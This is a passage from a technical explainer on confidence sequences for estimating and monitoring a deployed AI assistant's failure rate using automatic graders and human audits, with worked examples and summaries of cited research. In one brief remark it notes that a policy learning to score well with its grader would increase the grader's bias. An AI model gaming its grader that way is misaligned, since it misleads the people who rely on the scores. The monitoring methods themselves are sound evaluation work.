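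For a fixed ρ, this guarantee is weaker than it looks. Measured in standard errors, the interval widens like $\sqrt{\log n}$, while the largest errors grow only like $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$. Any such interval therefore eventually stops missing the true value, whatever α the company chooses. In practice, the interval's reliability depends on how good the normal approximation is when the company starts to rely on it.

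Kilian and colleagues estimated the average price of 103,333 flight tickets, the deforested share of 1,596 parcels of Amazon land, and the share of 16,743 galaxies with spiral arms. They split each dataset at random 1,000 times into a pool and a stream of labels. In most of their experiments, they began counting misses at 40 labels, a choice they call inherently arbitrary, and allowed a 10% chance of any miss. Fewer than 10% of runs had a miss, and the PPI++ intervals were consistently narrower than those from labels alone.

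In their supplement, Kilian and colleagues estimated how income varies with age in Californian census data. Coverage was satisfactory when they first took logarithms of the incomes. With the raw incomes, which include a few very large values, all the methods missed much more often. PPI without a prior had exceeded the 10% miss rate it was allowed by the time it had used about 500 labels, even though they counted misses only from label 100 onward.

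Rare failures cause a similar problem. The billing grader disagrees with the experts on 4.3% of answers, so there is a 17% chance that the first 40 audits contain no disagreements. The estimated variance of the disagreements is then zero, and with a very large pool the interval shrinks to a single point, the average grade. After 100 audits, the chance of having seen no disagreements is about 1%. A company with a better grader would have to wait longer because disagreements would be rarer. Kilian and colleagues suggest choosing the starting point by estimating the skewness of the data from a separate validation sample and applying a known bound on the error of the normal approximation.

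The grader must also stay the same throughout, because retraining it would change the distribution of the grades and disagreements. Only the weight given to its grades may change as audits come in.

### A prior on the grader's bias

A company may have good reason to think that its grader's errors roughly cancel out. Kilian and colleagues let it use that belief through a prior, a probability distribution centred on a net bias of zero. With a normal prior, the part of the interval that covers the average disagreement $\hat\Delta$ extends either side by

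$$\frac{\hat\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\log\frac{n\tau^2+1}{\alpha^2}+\frac{(\hat\Delta/\hat\sigma_\Delta)^2}{\tau^2+1/n}}$$

where $\hat\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the disagreements and τ is the spread of the prior, in units of that standard deviation. The last term is a penalty that grows with the observed bias. They suggest setting τ to one over the square root of a chosen number of audits, at which point the prior and the data carry equal weight.

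If the pool in the billing example were so large that the average grade had no noise, 1,000 audits without a prior would give an interval of 2.0 points either side. A prior tuned to 1,000 audits would narrow this to 1.7 points if the audits showed no net disagreement. But the experts found a net 2.3 points of missed failures, so the prior is wrong and the interval with the prior widens to 2.3 points either side. The prior helps only if the observed bias is below about 1.5 points.

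A wrong prior widens the interval but does not invalidate it, because the prior only sets how the gambler splits the starting capital among bets.

A wrong prior can still make the interval much wider. In one simulation, Kilian and colleagues varied the bias of the predictions from −1.2 to 1.2, with label noise that had a standard deviation of about 1. With 100 labels and their settings, the formula gives an interval about a quarter narrower than without a prior when the bias is zero, but three times as wide when the bias is 1. Priors with heavier tails, such as the Laplace and Student-t distributions, widened the interval less when they were wrong. On real data, priors helped at moderate numbers of labels for the flights, forest and galaxies datasets. They hurt estimates of the median activity of 61,150 gene promoters, because those predictions were biased.

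An AI company should be wary of a prior that centres grader bias on zero. Graders of rare failures often miss more failures than they wrongly flag, as the billing grader does, and a policy that learns to get high scores from its grader would increase this bias.

### Adding two sequences

When the pool is too small to ignore the noise in its average grade, Kilian and colleagues' version with a prior adds two separate confidence sequences, one for the average grade and one for the average disagreement. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does the same with exact sequences and audit coins. The goal there is to choose the best of several ways to run a service, such as different prompts for a customer-support assistant. A language model grades the transcripts, and people audit some of them.

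If the confidence sequences for the average grade and the average disagreement each have at most a 2.5% chance of ever missing, there is at least a 95% chance that neither ever does, however strongly the two depend on each other. When neither misses, the failure rate lies between the sum of their lower ends and the sum of their upper ends, because it equals the average grade plus the average disagreement. An explicit formula gives the half-widths, so the company doesn't need a grid of candidates. Audit probabilities may vary from output to output, as long as they never fall below a known minimum p.

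Ao and colleagues' intervals are very wide because their formula uses only the range of the data. An audited disagreement divided by the audit probability p lies between −1/p and 1/p, or between −10 and 10 if p = 0.1. The formula allows for the largest variance possible in that range, which is 100, while the actual variance in the billing example is about 0.43. After 10,000 answers, the half-width is 2.9 percentage points for the average grade and 48 for the average disagreement, so the interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 59%. The company would need about 8 million answers to narrow it to 2 points either side, which the betting method does with these 10,000.

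Adding the sequences accounts for little of this width. Ao and colleagues give a single sequence for the whole corrected score, based on the same kind of formula, and it still extends 46 points either side. When widths adapt to the actual variance, however, adding sequences widens the interval noticeably. Random errors in the average grade and the average disagreement partly cancel, but a sum of intervals allows for the worst in both at once. If the company used Kilian and colleagues' formula (without a prior) for each part and split the 5% equally, the billing interval would extend 3.0 points either side instead of 2.1. The extra width disappears when one part is much noisier than the other, because the company can then give the noisier part nearly all of the 5%.

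In one of Ao and colleagues' tests, a selection procedure based on the summed intervals compared four configurations. The intervals kept their coverage in all 1,000 runs, but the procedure had not identified a winner in any of them after 2,000 rounds.

The sum also requires a fixed grader, because the grader's average grade must stay constant. A company that wants to retrain the grader can use Ao and colleagues' single sequence or the betting method, whose intervals are much narrower.

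### Auditing a finite batch

Sometimes the company wants to know how many answers in a particular set were wrong, such as last month's 10,000, perhaps because it owes those customers a correction. If it audits all of them, no uncertainty remains, so a good interval should shrink to a single point as the number of audits approaches 10,000. None of the methods above produces intervals that do this, because they estimate the error rate of the process that produced the answers.

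Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) solve this problem for accountants in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*. An auditor has a list of recorded transactions and wants to know what fraction of their total value is misstated. Checking a transaction takes human labour, while scoring every transaction with an AI system takes little effort. Each score, which they call side information, corresponds to the automatic grader's grade.

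Write $w_i$ for the weight of item i, its share of the total value, and $y_i$ for the verdict, which may be any fraction from 0 to 1. The target is the sum of $w_i y_i$ over the whole list. At each step the auditor draws one item I from those not yet audited, with probability $q_t(I)$. For a candidate m, the wealth is multiplied by

$$1+\lambda_t\left(\frac{w_I\,y_I}{q_t(I)} - \Bigl(m-\sum_{\text{audited}} w_i y_i\Bigr)\right)$$

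The term in the inner brackets is the amount of misstatement that must remain in the unaudited items if m is the true value. The expected value of the weighted verdict then equals that amount, so the game is fair and Ville's inequality applies.

With equal weights, the bet is on the failure rate among the remaining answers. A candidate of 8% implies 800 failures in the batch of 10,000. If the first 5,000 audits have found 390, the other 5,000 answers would have to contain 410, or 8.2%. If 9,500 audits have found 741, the last 500 would have to contain 59, or 11.8%. As the audits continue, a wrong candidate implies a less and less plausible rate for the remaining answers, so these sequences narrow toward the batch's true failure rate.

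Arithmetic also limits the batch's possible failure rate. After those 9,500 audits, the rate must lie between 7.41% and 12.41%, because the remaining 500 answers can contain anywhere from 0 to 500 failures. Shekhar and colleagues intersect these guaranteed bounds with the betting interval. The bounds matter only near the end when answers are weighted equally, but they help much sooner when a few items carry most of the weight, as they would if an AI company weighted each answer by the money at stake.

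When items have unequal weights, Shekhar and colleagues recommend drawing them in proportion to their weight, which minimises the largest possible score and so permits larger bets. In their simulations, large transactions were on average between 10 and 1,000 times the size of small ones, and the auditor stopped once a 95% interval was at most 5 points wide. Over 500 trials, the auditor always had to check every transaction when drawing uniformly without the arithmetic bounds, but had to check far fewer when drawing in proportion to weight.

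To use the grades, they add a correction to each score:

$$\beta_t\,\bigl(g_I-\bar g_t\bigr)$$

where $\bar g_t$ is the average grade the auditor would expect from the draw. The company has grades for the whole batch, so it knows this average exactly, and the correction averages zero whatever the grader's quality. The weight $\beta_t$ depends only on past audits and lies between −1 and 1. When grades track verdicts it is negative, and the correction removes variation that the grades already explain. In simulations with 200 transactions, the saving in audits grew with the correlation between scores and truth. When the correlation was low, the learned weight reduced the influence of the scores.

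In the billing example, these scores would lie between about −0.9 and 1.1, compared with −9 and 10 for the earlier ones, because the gambler now bets once per audit and nothing is divided by an audit probability of 0.1. If the disagreements were spread evenly over the 1,000 audits, a constant bet of 0.4 with full weight on the grader would give an interval of about 6.9% to 10.4% for the batch's failure rate.

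Shekhar and colleagues also consider drawing items in proportion to weight times grade, which works better still if every grade is within, say, 10% of the truth. A grader that marks each answer 0 or 1 can't meet that condition, and sampling by its grades would give every missed failure no chance of being audited.

The coverage is exact, and the only randomness comes from the auditor's draws. The guarantee holds even if the answers depend on one another or the policy changed several times during the month. The company can also retrain the grader between audits and regrade the remaining answers, since the correction averages zero for any grades fixed before the draw. However, the interval describes only this batch. Even a full audit of 10,000 answers leaves an ordinary standard error of about 0.3 percentage points when estimating the assistant's general failure rate.

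### Choosing a construction

The last column of the table gives the 95% interval in the billing example, with 10,000 graded answers and 1,000 audits.

| Construction | Coverage | Audit coins | Updating the grader | With few audits | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting on corrected scores | Exact | Needed, with known probabilities | Allowed after every audit | Valid but wide | 6.7% to 10.6% |
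| Asymptotic sequence (Kilian and colleagues) | Approximate, from a late enough start | Not needed, but audited outputs must be representative | Not allowed, except for its weight | May miss too often | 6.5% to 10.7% |
| The same with a prior | Approximate, from a late enough start | Not needed, but audited outputs must be representative | Not allowed, except for its weight | May miss too often | Narrower if the grader's net bias is small, otherwise wider |
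| Sum of two sequences (Ao and colleagues) | Exact | Needed, with a known minimum probability | Not allowed | Valid but too wide to use | 0% to 59% |
| Finite batch (Shekhar and colleagues) | Exact, for this batch only | Replaced by random draws from the list | Allowed for unaudited items | Valid but wide | 6.9% to 10.4% |

Betting on corrected scores is the natural choice for a live assistant whose answers the company can sample as they appear. It is valid from the first audit, and the grader can improve during monitoring. The finite-batch method is better when the outputs already exist and the company wants to know their error rate, as with a fixed test set or a month of answers under review.

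The asymptotic sequence suits a company that has many grades for outputs it can no longer audit, or verdicts with no natural maximum. The company should collect at least a few hundred audits before acting on the interval, and more if the grader rarely errs. It should add a prior only if earlier audits of the same grader showed a small net bias. The sum of two sequences is useful mainly when the grades and the disagreements come from separate sources and nobody can combine them output by output. The widths should then adapt to the observed variance.

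## What does the interval describe when the model changes between checks?

Companies typically deploy a new version of an assistant, or checkpoint, every few weeks, and customers ask different questions after events such as a price rise. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions with a failure rate of 2%, then an update raises the rate to 6% and it answers another 1,000. "The failure rate" could now refer to any of four quantities that a team might want to estimate.

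| Target | Value after 2,000 answers | Method | Assumption about the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed rate | There isn't one | Betting on corrected scores | It never changes |
| Running average of all rates so far | 4% | Empirical-Bernstein or asymptotic sequence | None |
| Rate of each checkpoint | 2% and 6% | Restart at each checkpoint | It is constant within a checkpoint |
| Rate now | 6% | Window of recent answers | It changes slowly |

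### Why betting needs a constant rate

Write $\theta_t$ for the chance that output t fails, given everything that happened before it. A bet of size $\lambda_t$ against a candidate m multiplies the wealth on average by

$$1+\lambda_t(\theta_t-m)$$

If the model's error rate is constant, every bet against the candidate rate equal to it is fair, so Ville's inequality limits the probability that the confidence sequence ever excludes that rate. If the error rate changes, no single candidate makes every bet fair. For example, if the error rate is below 4% for the first 1,000 answers and above 4% for the next 1,000, a gambler betting against a candidate of 4% has an edge by betting first on correct answers and then on errors.

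When the model changes between checks, part of the guarantee still holds: the lower end of the interval stays at or below the highest error rate so far, and the upper end stays at or above the lowest. At an error level of 5%, each of these statements has at most a 2.5% chance of ever failing. The first holds because a gambler who bets on failures, against a candidate rate at least as high as every rate so far, has made no favourable bets. The gambler's wealth is therefore a supermartingale and probably never reaches the threshold for excluding that candidate. The same argument applies to the upper end, with a gambler who bets on successes.

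Together they guarantee little. After the update, an interval from 5.0% to 5.5% would satisfy both without containing the old rate, the new rate, or the running average.

The interval can even become empty. If the rate is constant, a candidate that has dropped out can stay out permanently, which keeps the interval as narrow as possible. Suppose a company follows this rule and the interval has narrowed to 1.7% to 2.3% when the rate jumps to 6%. New failures raise the lower end, and once it passes 2.3%, no candidates remain. Howard and colleagues note that a drifting rate would be the likely explanation for an empty interval, and recommend keeping each interval as computed instead of intersecting it with earlier ones.

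Letting candidates return prevents this, but with small bets the interval settles around an average of the rates weighted by bet size, rather than the running average. This is because the logarithm of wealth is then roughly the sum of $\lambda_t(Z_t-m)$. The usual rules shrink the bets over time, which gives early outputs more weight. With weights proportional to $1/\sqrt{t\log(t+1)}$, the weighted average in the example is 3.0% after 2,000 answers, while the running average is 4%.

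In a simulation in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, the true mean changes abruptly after 1,000 observations, and the betting interval stops covering the running average. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, simulated a drop in the mean from 0.8 to 0.2 and found that a closed-form relative of the betting interval also stopped covering the running average.

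A constant bet would remove the unequal weights, but the proof would still fail because the running average changes at every step. The company would have to recompute all past bets against a new candidate each time, and the resulting wealth would not be a supermartingale.

### A supermartingale for the running average

Howard and colleagues solved this problem with a different process. They use empirical Bernstein intervals, whose width adapts to the variance observed in the data. Their theorem covers observations between any two known limits, so it applies to corrected scores.

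Before each output, the company predicts its corrected score with a number $\hat z_t$ between 0 and 1, such as the average of earlier scores. With an audit probability of 0.1, scores run from −9 to 10, so the prediction is never off by more than 10. In general it is never off by more than 1/π, and the scaled error

$$d_t=\pi\,(Z_t-\hat z_t)$$

lies between −1 and 1. For a fixed λ between 0 and 1, the process is

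$$M_t=\exp\Bigl\{\lambda\pi\sum_{i=1}^{t}(Z_i-\theta_i)-\psi(\lambda)\sum_{i=1}^{t}d_i^2\Bigr\},\qquad \psi(\lambda)=-\log(1-\lambda)-\lambda$$

The first sum measures how much the scores have exceeded the true rates in total. The second is a penalty for how much the scores vary.

The proof that $M_t$ is a supermartingale is short. Fan's inequality, an elementary fact about exponentials, states that $\exp\{\lambda x-\psi(\lambda)x^2\}\le 1+\lambda x$ for every x ≥ −1. Put $x=d_t$ and take the average given the past. The average of $d_t$ is $b_t=\pi(\theta_t-\hat z_t)$, so

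$$E\bigl[\exp\{\lambda d_t-\psi(\lambda)d_t^2\}\mid\text{past}\bigr]\le 1+\lambda b_t\le e^{\lambda b_t}$$

Dividing by $e^{\lambda b_t}$ replaces $d_t$ in the first term of the exponent with $d_t-b_t$, which is $\pi(Z_t-\theta_t)$. Each output therefore multiplies $M_t$ by a factor that averages at most 1.

This step works for any value of $\theta_t$, so the rate may jump, drift or oscillate. And because λ is the same throughout, the rates enter the formula only through their sum, which is t times the running average $\bar\theta_t$. Applying Ville's inequality in both directions gives, with probability at least 1 − α,

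$$|\bar Z_t-\bar\theta_t|<\frac{\log(2/\alpha)+\psi(\lambda)\sum_{i\le t} d_i^2}{\lambda\pi t}\quad\text{for all } t$$

where $\bar Z_t$ is the average corrected score.

In the billing example, 10,000 answers had an average corrected score of 8.5%, and the squared scaled errors add up to about 46.5. With λ = 0.3, the interval extends 2.1 percentage points either side, from 6.4% to 10.6%. The betting method with a constant bet gave 6.7% to 10.6%, so allowing the rate to change widens the interval by only about 0.3 percentage points here.

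A sudden change doesn't make the predictions much worse either. If the rate jumps from 2% to 6%, the old average is off by 0.04, which adds 0.0016 to the squared error of each score. The scores in the billing data have a variance of about 0.47, so the interval hardly widens.

### Making the interval keep shrinking

As with a constant bet, the interval eventually stops narrowing if λ stays the same. The company can again average over many values of λ. An alternative, called stitching, divides time into stretches of growing length, with a different λ and a share of the error level for each. Howard and colleagues used stitching to get an explicit 95% interval for observations between 0 and 1. It extends

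$$\frac{1.7\sqrt{V_t\,(\log\log 2V_t+3.8)}+3.4\log\log 2V_t+13}{t}$$

either side of the average, where $V_t$ is the sum of squared differences between each observation and the average of those before it, or 1 if that sum is smaller.

The formula is easy to program, but it gives unnecessarily wide intervals when audits are rare. To use it with π = 0.1, the company must rescale scores that span 19 units to the range from 0 to 1, then multiply the interval's width by 19. After 10,000 billing answers, the interval extends 5.8 percentage points on either side, and the constant 13 accounts for 2.5 of them.

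Chugg and Ramdas offer a newer closed-form interval, based on a variant of Fan's inequality that swaps the observed error and the free parameter, which makes it easier to average over the parameter. With their recommended setting, the interval for the billing scores extends 2.9 points on either side. They report that it is the tightest closed-form interval they have found for a changing mean, up to about a million observations. It is usable only after enough variation has accumulated. This usually took them fewer than 100 observations, but it would take about 5,000 billing scores because most of those are zero. A version that requires a numerical search works from the start.

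Both formulas require the company to know the smallest audit probability, since this sets the range of the scores. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* avoids this requirement by limiting the grades. If a grade never exceeds k times the audit probability of its output, the corrected score never falls below −k, however small that probability is. This lower limit is enough to compute the lower end of the interval. For the upper end, the company applies the same method to successes instead of failures.

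### An approximate version

Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, provide an asymptotic sequence for the running average. It resembles the one that Kilian and colleagues use for a pool of grades, but it does not require the observations to be independent or to come from one distribution. It has three conditions:

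- The total variance of the scores must grow without limit. It does if failures keep happening, or if the grader keeps making mistakes that random audits can catch.
- Extreme scores must be rare enough. When the audit probability has a fixed minimum, the scores are bounded and this condition holds as long as the variance doesn't fade away.
- The company must be able to estimate the average variance consistently.

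The third condition needs some care because the ordinary sample variance also includes changes in the error rate. In the 2% and 6% example, these changes add 0.0004 to a variance of a few tenths, which widens the interval very slightly.

In the billing example, the sequence tuned for 10,000 answers extends 2.1 points on either side of the estimate. It is about as narrow as the exact interval with a single well-chosen λ, and it keeps shrinking. Like other asymptotic sequences, it isn't reliable when the company has seen only a handful of audited disagreements.

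### Running averages in practice

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, built a monitor on the running average, which they call the running risk. The monitor gives a warning when a lower bound on the running risk exceeds an upper bound on the model's error rate before deployment by more than a tolerance. They chose Howard and colleagues' bounds over betting-based ones because deployment data may keep drifting.

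Their monitor needs true labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) added automatic grades. In each round, the company computes a PPI estimate from a batch of graded outputs and at least one output with a true label. The empirical-Bernstein bound then covers the average over rounds. The company can adjust how much weight the grades get, but the weight for a round may depend only on earlier rounds, because tuning it on the current round's labels could bias the estimate.

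This average counts every round equally. If a round is a day, a Sunday with 100 answers counts as much as a Monday with 10,000. A company that cares about the number of affected customers should average over answers or use rounds of equal size.

A company can also ask what share of the answers it has already given were failures, which is slightly different from the average chance of failure. *Design-Based Inference for Multi-arm Bandits* (Ham, Bojinov and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach to experiments that change as results arrive. It treats the outcomes as fixed, however they were produced, and only the assignment as random. In monitoring, the random part is the choice of which answers to audit. Averaged over that choice, the corrected score for each answer equals the actual verdict $y_t$, so the same supermartingale works with $y_t$ in place of $\theta_t$.

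For this target, the grade can serve as the prediction $\hat z_t$. The scaled error is then zero unless an audit overturns the grade, and the sum of squares is the number of overturned grades. The billing example had 43, which gives an interval that extends about 2.0 percentage points either side of the estimated share of these 10,000 answers that failed.

### How old successes dilute new failures

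The running average is a good target for a company that wants to know how many customers have received a wrong answer. In the opening example, 4% of 2,000 answers is 80 failures. The running average is a poor measure of the current assistant's error rate, because it still includes all the earlier answers.

| Answers since the update | Current rate | Running average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 2.0% |
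| 500 | 6% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 4.0% |
| 3,000 | 6% | 5.0% |
| 9,000 | 6% | 5.6% |

After the error rate changes, the running average gets halfway to the new rate only when the assistant has given as many answers since the change as it gave before it. If the assistant had given 10,000 answers at a 2% error rate, the average would be only 2.2% after 500 more answers at 6%. A new problem therefore takes longer to show up in the average when the assistant has a longer record of low error rates.

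Suppose the company tolerates an error rate of up to 4%. The assistant's error rate exceeds that from the first answer after the update, but the running average doesn't reach 4% for another 1,000 answers. An alarm that waits for the average's lower confidence bound to reach 4% would come even later.

Dilution also makes the running average slow to reflect an improvement. If the company withdraws the update after 1,000 answers and the error rate returns to 2%, the running average is 4% at that point and takes another 2,000 answers to fall to 3%.

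Collecting more data doesn't turn an interval for the running average error rate into an interval for the current error rate. The interval may be very narrow and contain the true average while the current rate is three times as high.

### Restarting at each checkpoint

If the company knows when the policy changed, it can start a new confidence sequence at that point. The policy is fixed within a checkpoint, so if the customers' questions are also stable, the failure rate is constant and the betting method is valid again. If the questions may drift, an empirical-Bernstein sequence covers the average failure rate since the checkpoint began, excluding earlier versions.

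Each new sequence brings another chance of a miss. To keep the total within α, the company can give checkpoint k an error level of

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\alpha}{k(k+1)}$$

These shares never add up to more than α, however many checkpoints there are. Because 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the intermediate terms cancel and the first n shares add up to α(1 − 1/(n+1)). With α = 5%, the first checkpoint gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The probability that any checkpoint's interval ever misses is then at most 5%.

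Although the shares shrink quickly, the intervals widen slowly because their width depends on the square root of the logarithm of $1/\alpha_k$. For the same number of outputs, the intervals for the first, tenth and hundredth checkpoints are about 9%, 50% and 90% wider than the interval from a single sequence that has the whole 5%. A company that knows it will deploy exactly ten checkpoints can give each 0.5%, which makes every interval about 27% wider.

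Discarding the old data usually widens the interval more than dividing the 5% among checkpoints does. For the second checkpoint, with the same variance as in the billing data and λ chosen for the sample size, the empirical-Bernstein interval extends 2.6 points either side after 10,000 answers, compared with 2.1 if the checkpoint had the whole 5%. After 1,000 answers, it extends about 11 points. A company that deploys a new checkpoint every 1,000 answers would never learn much about any of them unless it audited more often.

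The company can deploy a new checkpoint without planning it in advance, even in response to a bad interval, because each sequence's guarantee holds regardless of what happened before the sequence started. But the company must choose each starting point before it sees the results that follow. If it looks back over a month of results and starts the sequence just after a run of failures, the guarantee no longer applies.

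Some teams may prefer to give every checkpoint a full 5% error probability. Then, on average, at most one checkpoint in twenty will ever have a wrong interval. This is reasonable if each checkpoint leads to a separate decision and one mistake is tolerable. It doesn't support a statement about the whole history, such as "no version's error rate ever exceeded 8%".

A company could also restart whenever the data suggest a change. Howard and colleagues describe an A/B testing platform (which compares versions of a website) that discards all its data when its intersected interval becomes empty. They note that the estimate can then go from very precise to almost uninformative in one step, and may have been misleading just before the reset. A company that restarts at known deployments can at least explain the sudden loss of precision.

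### Windows and the rate now

A company cannot always tell when a change happened. Customers may slowly start asking harder questions, or a supplier may alter a tool that the assistant uses. The company can then estimate the average error rate over a window of recent answers, such as the last 10,000.

In the billing example, the interval for a single window at a preset time would extend about 2.1 points either side of the estimate. But a sliding window produces a new interval every day, so the company has to divide α among the windows as it does among checkpoints. After a year, the interval would extend about 4.9 points either side, and it would keep widening slowly because each new window gets a smaller share of α but holds the same number of answers.

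Subtracting one running total from another gives a valid interval for any window of answers, because all the running-average intervals hold at once. But this interval is much too wide, because the uncertainty in both totals is spread over only the few recent answers in the window. For the last 1,000 of the 10,000 billing answers, it would extend about 41 points on either side of the estimate.

Even a perfect interval for a window describes only the average error rate over the recent past. To say anything about the present rate, the company has to assume a limit on how quickly the rate changes. If it can move by at most 1 percentage point per 10,000 answers, the average over the last 10,000 is within half a point of the present rate, and the company can add half a point to each side of the interval. Without such a limit, past data can't rule out a change that happened a minute ago. I think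 a company should therefore treat any estimate of the present rate as depending on an assumption about stability as well as on the data.

### When the company trains on the audits

Many companies will use the audit verdicts to improve the assistant as well as to estimate its error rate. The intervals for the running average remain valid when they do, under the same conditions as when a company retrains the grader. The company must choose each version of the policy using only past data, then obtain a new output from that version. It must then use a new random draw to decide whether to audit that output, with a probability that doesn't depend on the unseen verdict.

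The corrected score then has an average, given the past, of $\theta_t$, the failure rate of the version that was running. This is the only condition the supermartingale requires, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer, a training algorithm or chance changed the policy. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* likewise allows a learning algorithm to change the data-collection rule after every observation.

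When audResults lead to changes in the model, the interval's target depends on which answers were audited. Suppose an early audit happens to catch the assistant quoting an old tariff, and the company trains the mistake away. If the random draw had skipped that answer, the mistake might have lasted for months. The two histories have different policies and different running averages, and the interval covers the running average from the history that occurred. It doesn't estimate what the failure rate would have been with a different set of audits or with no training.

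Training also makes the running average harder to use, because the policy changes every few answers, too often for a restart to be informative. The company can save an occasional checkpoint, have it answer new questions and audit those answers separately. This gives an interval for that checkpoint while training continues.

A method that allows adaptive data collection does not necessarily allow a changing model or repeated checks. For example, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies platforms that use past human votes to decide which pair of language models people should compare next. It combines the votes with grades from an automatic judge to rank the models. The models and the population of prompts stay fixed, so the target is a single ranking, and the guarantee holds only at an evaluation time chosen in advance.

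### Reused prompts

Companies often test every checkpoint on the same prompts because a fixed set is convenient and makes versions easier to compare. Suppose the set contains 500 customer questions. If the assistant answers them afresh each time and the company makes a new random selection of answers for human audit, the interval is valid for the average failure rate on those 500 questions.

The running-average methods matter even if the policy doesn't change. Some questions are harder than others, so if the assistant goes through the set in a fixed order, the failure rate changes from one question to the next. After each complete pass, the running average of these rates equals the failure rate for the whole set. Betting methods would require each question to be drawn at random.

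However narrow this interval becomes, it doesn't account for the difference between the set and the questions that customers will ask. Suppose the company drew the 500 questions at random from customers' questions, the deployment failure rate is 5%, and the assistant either always or never fails on a given question. The failure rate on the set then estimates the deployment rate with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Auditing the same questions again doesn't reduce this error, and each new checkpoint is tested on the same sample.

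Training on the set is a bigger problem. An assistant that memorises the correct answers may fail on 1% of the set while still failing on 5% of customers' questions. An interval around 1% would be correct for the set but useless for estimating the error rate in deployment. Using the set to choose among checkpoints has a similar effect, even without training on it. If 20 checkpoints all have a true error rate of 5% but fail on different questions, the one with the lowest error rate on the set will look about 1.8 percentage points better than it is.

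Reusing the audit coin flips along with the prompts can make the interval wrong even for the prompt set. Suppose the company picks 50 of the 500 questions once and always audits those. The grader misses failures on 10 of the 500 questions, and one of these is among the 50. That audited miss adds 2 percentage points to the estimate because it represents all 10. The company then trains the assistant to answer that question correctly. The estimate falls by 2 points, but the failure rate on the set falls by only 0.2 points because the assistant still fails the other nine. As with auditing every tenth answer, the audit probability given the past was never 10%.

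Drawing new coins for every pass solves that problem. To learn about deployment, the company also needs new customer questions, sampled after it has chosen the checkpoint and kept out of training until their audits are complete.

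## How soon does a monitor notice that a model has got worse?

A company can turn any of these intervals into an alarm that sounds when one end crosses a set limit. Statisticians call the time between a harmful change and the alarm the detection delay. A company usually has to accept more false alarms or pay for more audits to shorten this delay.

### An alarm on the running average

The running-average monitor that Podkopaev and Ramdas built raises the alarm the first time that

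$$L_t > U + \epsilon$$

where $L_t$ is the lower confidence bound on the running average, U is the upper bound on the original failure rate from audits before launch, and ε is the tolerance.

If the running average never exceeds the original rate by more than ε, an alarm can occur only if U is too low or $L_t$ is at some point too high. If the company allows a 2.5% chance of each error, the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%, however often it checks.

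Uncertainty about the original rate makes this alarm less sensitive. If the experts found 50 failures in 1,000 answers before launch, U is about 6.5%, and with a tolerance of 2 percentage points the alarm threshold is 8.5%. If the original rate really was 5%, a lasting rise to 8% exceeds the tolerance but will probably never trigger the alarm, no matter how much data the company collects. More audits before launch would lower U. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit, such as 8%, which needs no comparison with the original rate.

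Many other monitors test whether the inputs have changed. Customers may start asking about a new tariff that the assistant explains well, and an alarm would prompt a needless investigation. Such changes don't set off an alarm based on the failure rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this with a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it distorted images in batches of 50. The alarm was set for a 10-point rise in the error rate. Over 50 runs for each distortion, only shifting the digits within the image consistently raised the error rate that much, though it is arguably the mildest distortion to the human eye. In a similar test with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

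### What the grader adds

Zhang and colleagues keep this alarm rule but use a PPI estimate for each round:

$$\hat R_t = \eta_t\,\bar g_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_{t,j}-\eta_t\, g_{t,j}\bigr)$$

Here $\bar g_t$ is the average grade of the unlabelled outputs in round t, and the sum covers the n labelled outputs. As in PPI++, the weight $\eta_t$ sets how much the estimate relies on the grader, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. Zhang and colleagues compute $\eta_t$ from the previous 60 rounds. They found that shorter windows work better for abrupt changes and longer ones for gradual changes.

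With one labelled and 15 unlabelled outputs per round, the best weight reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction of 15ρ²/16, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and grades. The billing grader has a correlation of about 0.67, so using it would reduce the variance by 42%.

Zhang and colleagues used this ratio of one to 15 in their experiments, with a total error level of 25%. In the main language-model test, they monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, as it answered questions from several benchmarks. A second language model answered the same questions, and its answers served as the answer key for the unlabelled questions. From step 200, the researchers added harder questions, chosen because a larger model had failed them. The running average crossed the limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised the alarm at around step 500, and a monitor using only the labels raised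 it at around step 530.

Another experiment used an image classifier whose input images were gradually made noisier. The error rate crossed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760 with a larger network as the grader, compared with 800 for labels alone. In a further test, which used the classifier's own confidence instead of a separate grader and measured risk by squared error, the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 790.

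The gains were modest. In the language-model test, the grader removed 30 of the roughly 250 steps (12%) between the crossing and the alarm. This saved 30 labels, and the degraded model answered about 480 fewer questions, but the second model had to answer about 8,000. Better graders helped more. The table below lists average alarm times, and its last column gives the reduction in delay from the roughly 250 steps that labels alone needed after the crossing.

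| Model supplying the grades | Alarm with fixed weight of 1 | Alarm with tuned weight | Delay saved with tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | step 528 | step 509 | 8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | step 519 | step 498 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | step 492 | step 477 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | step 486 | step 472 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | step 461 | step 450 | 32% |

With a fixed weight, the weakest grader saved almost no time. Tuning the weight made the alarm sound about 20 steps earlier for the two weakest graders and 11 steps earlier for the strongest. Tuning takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to skip it.

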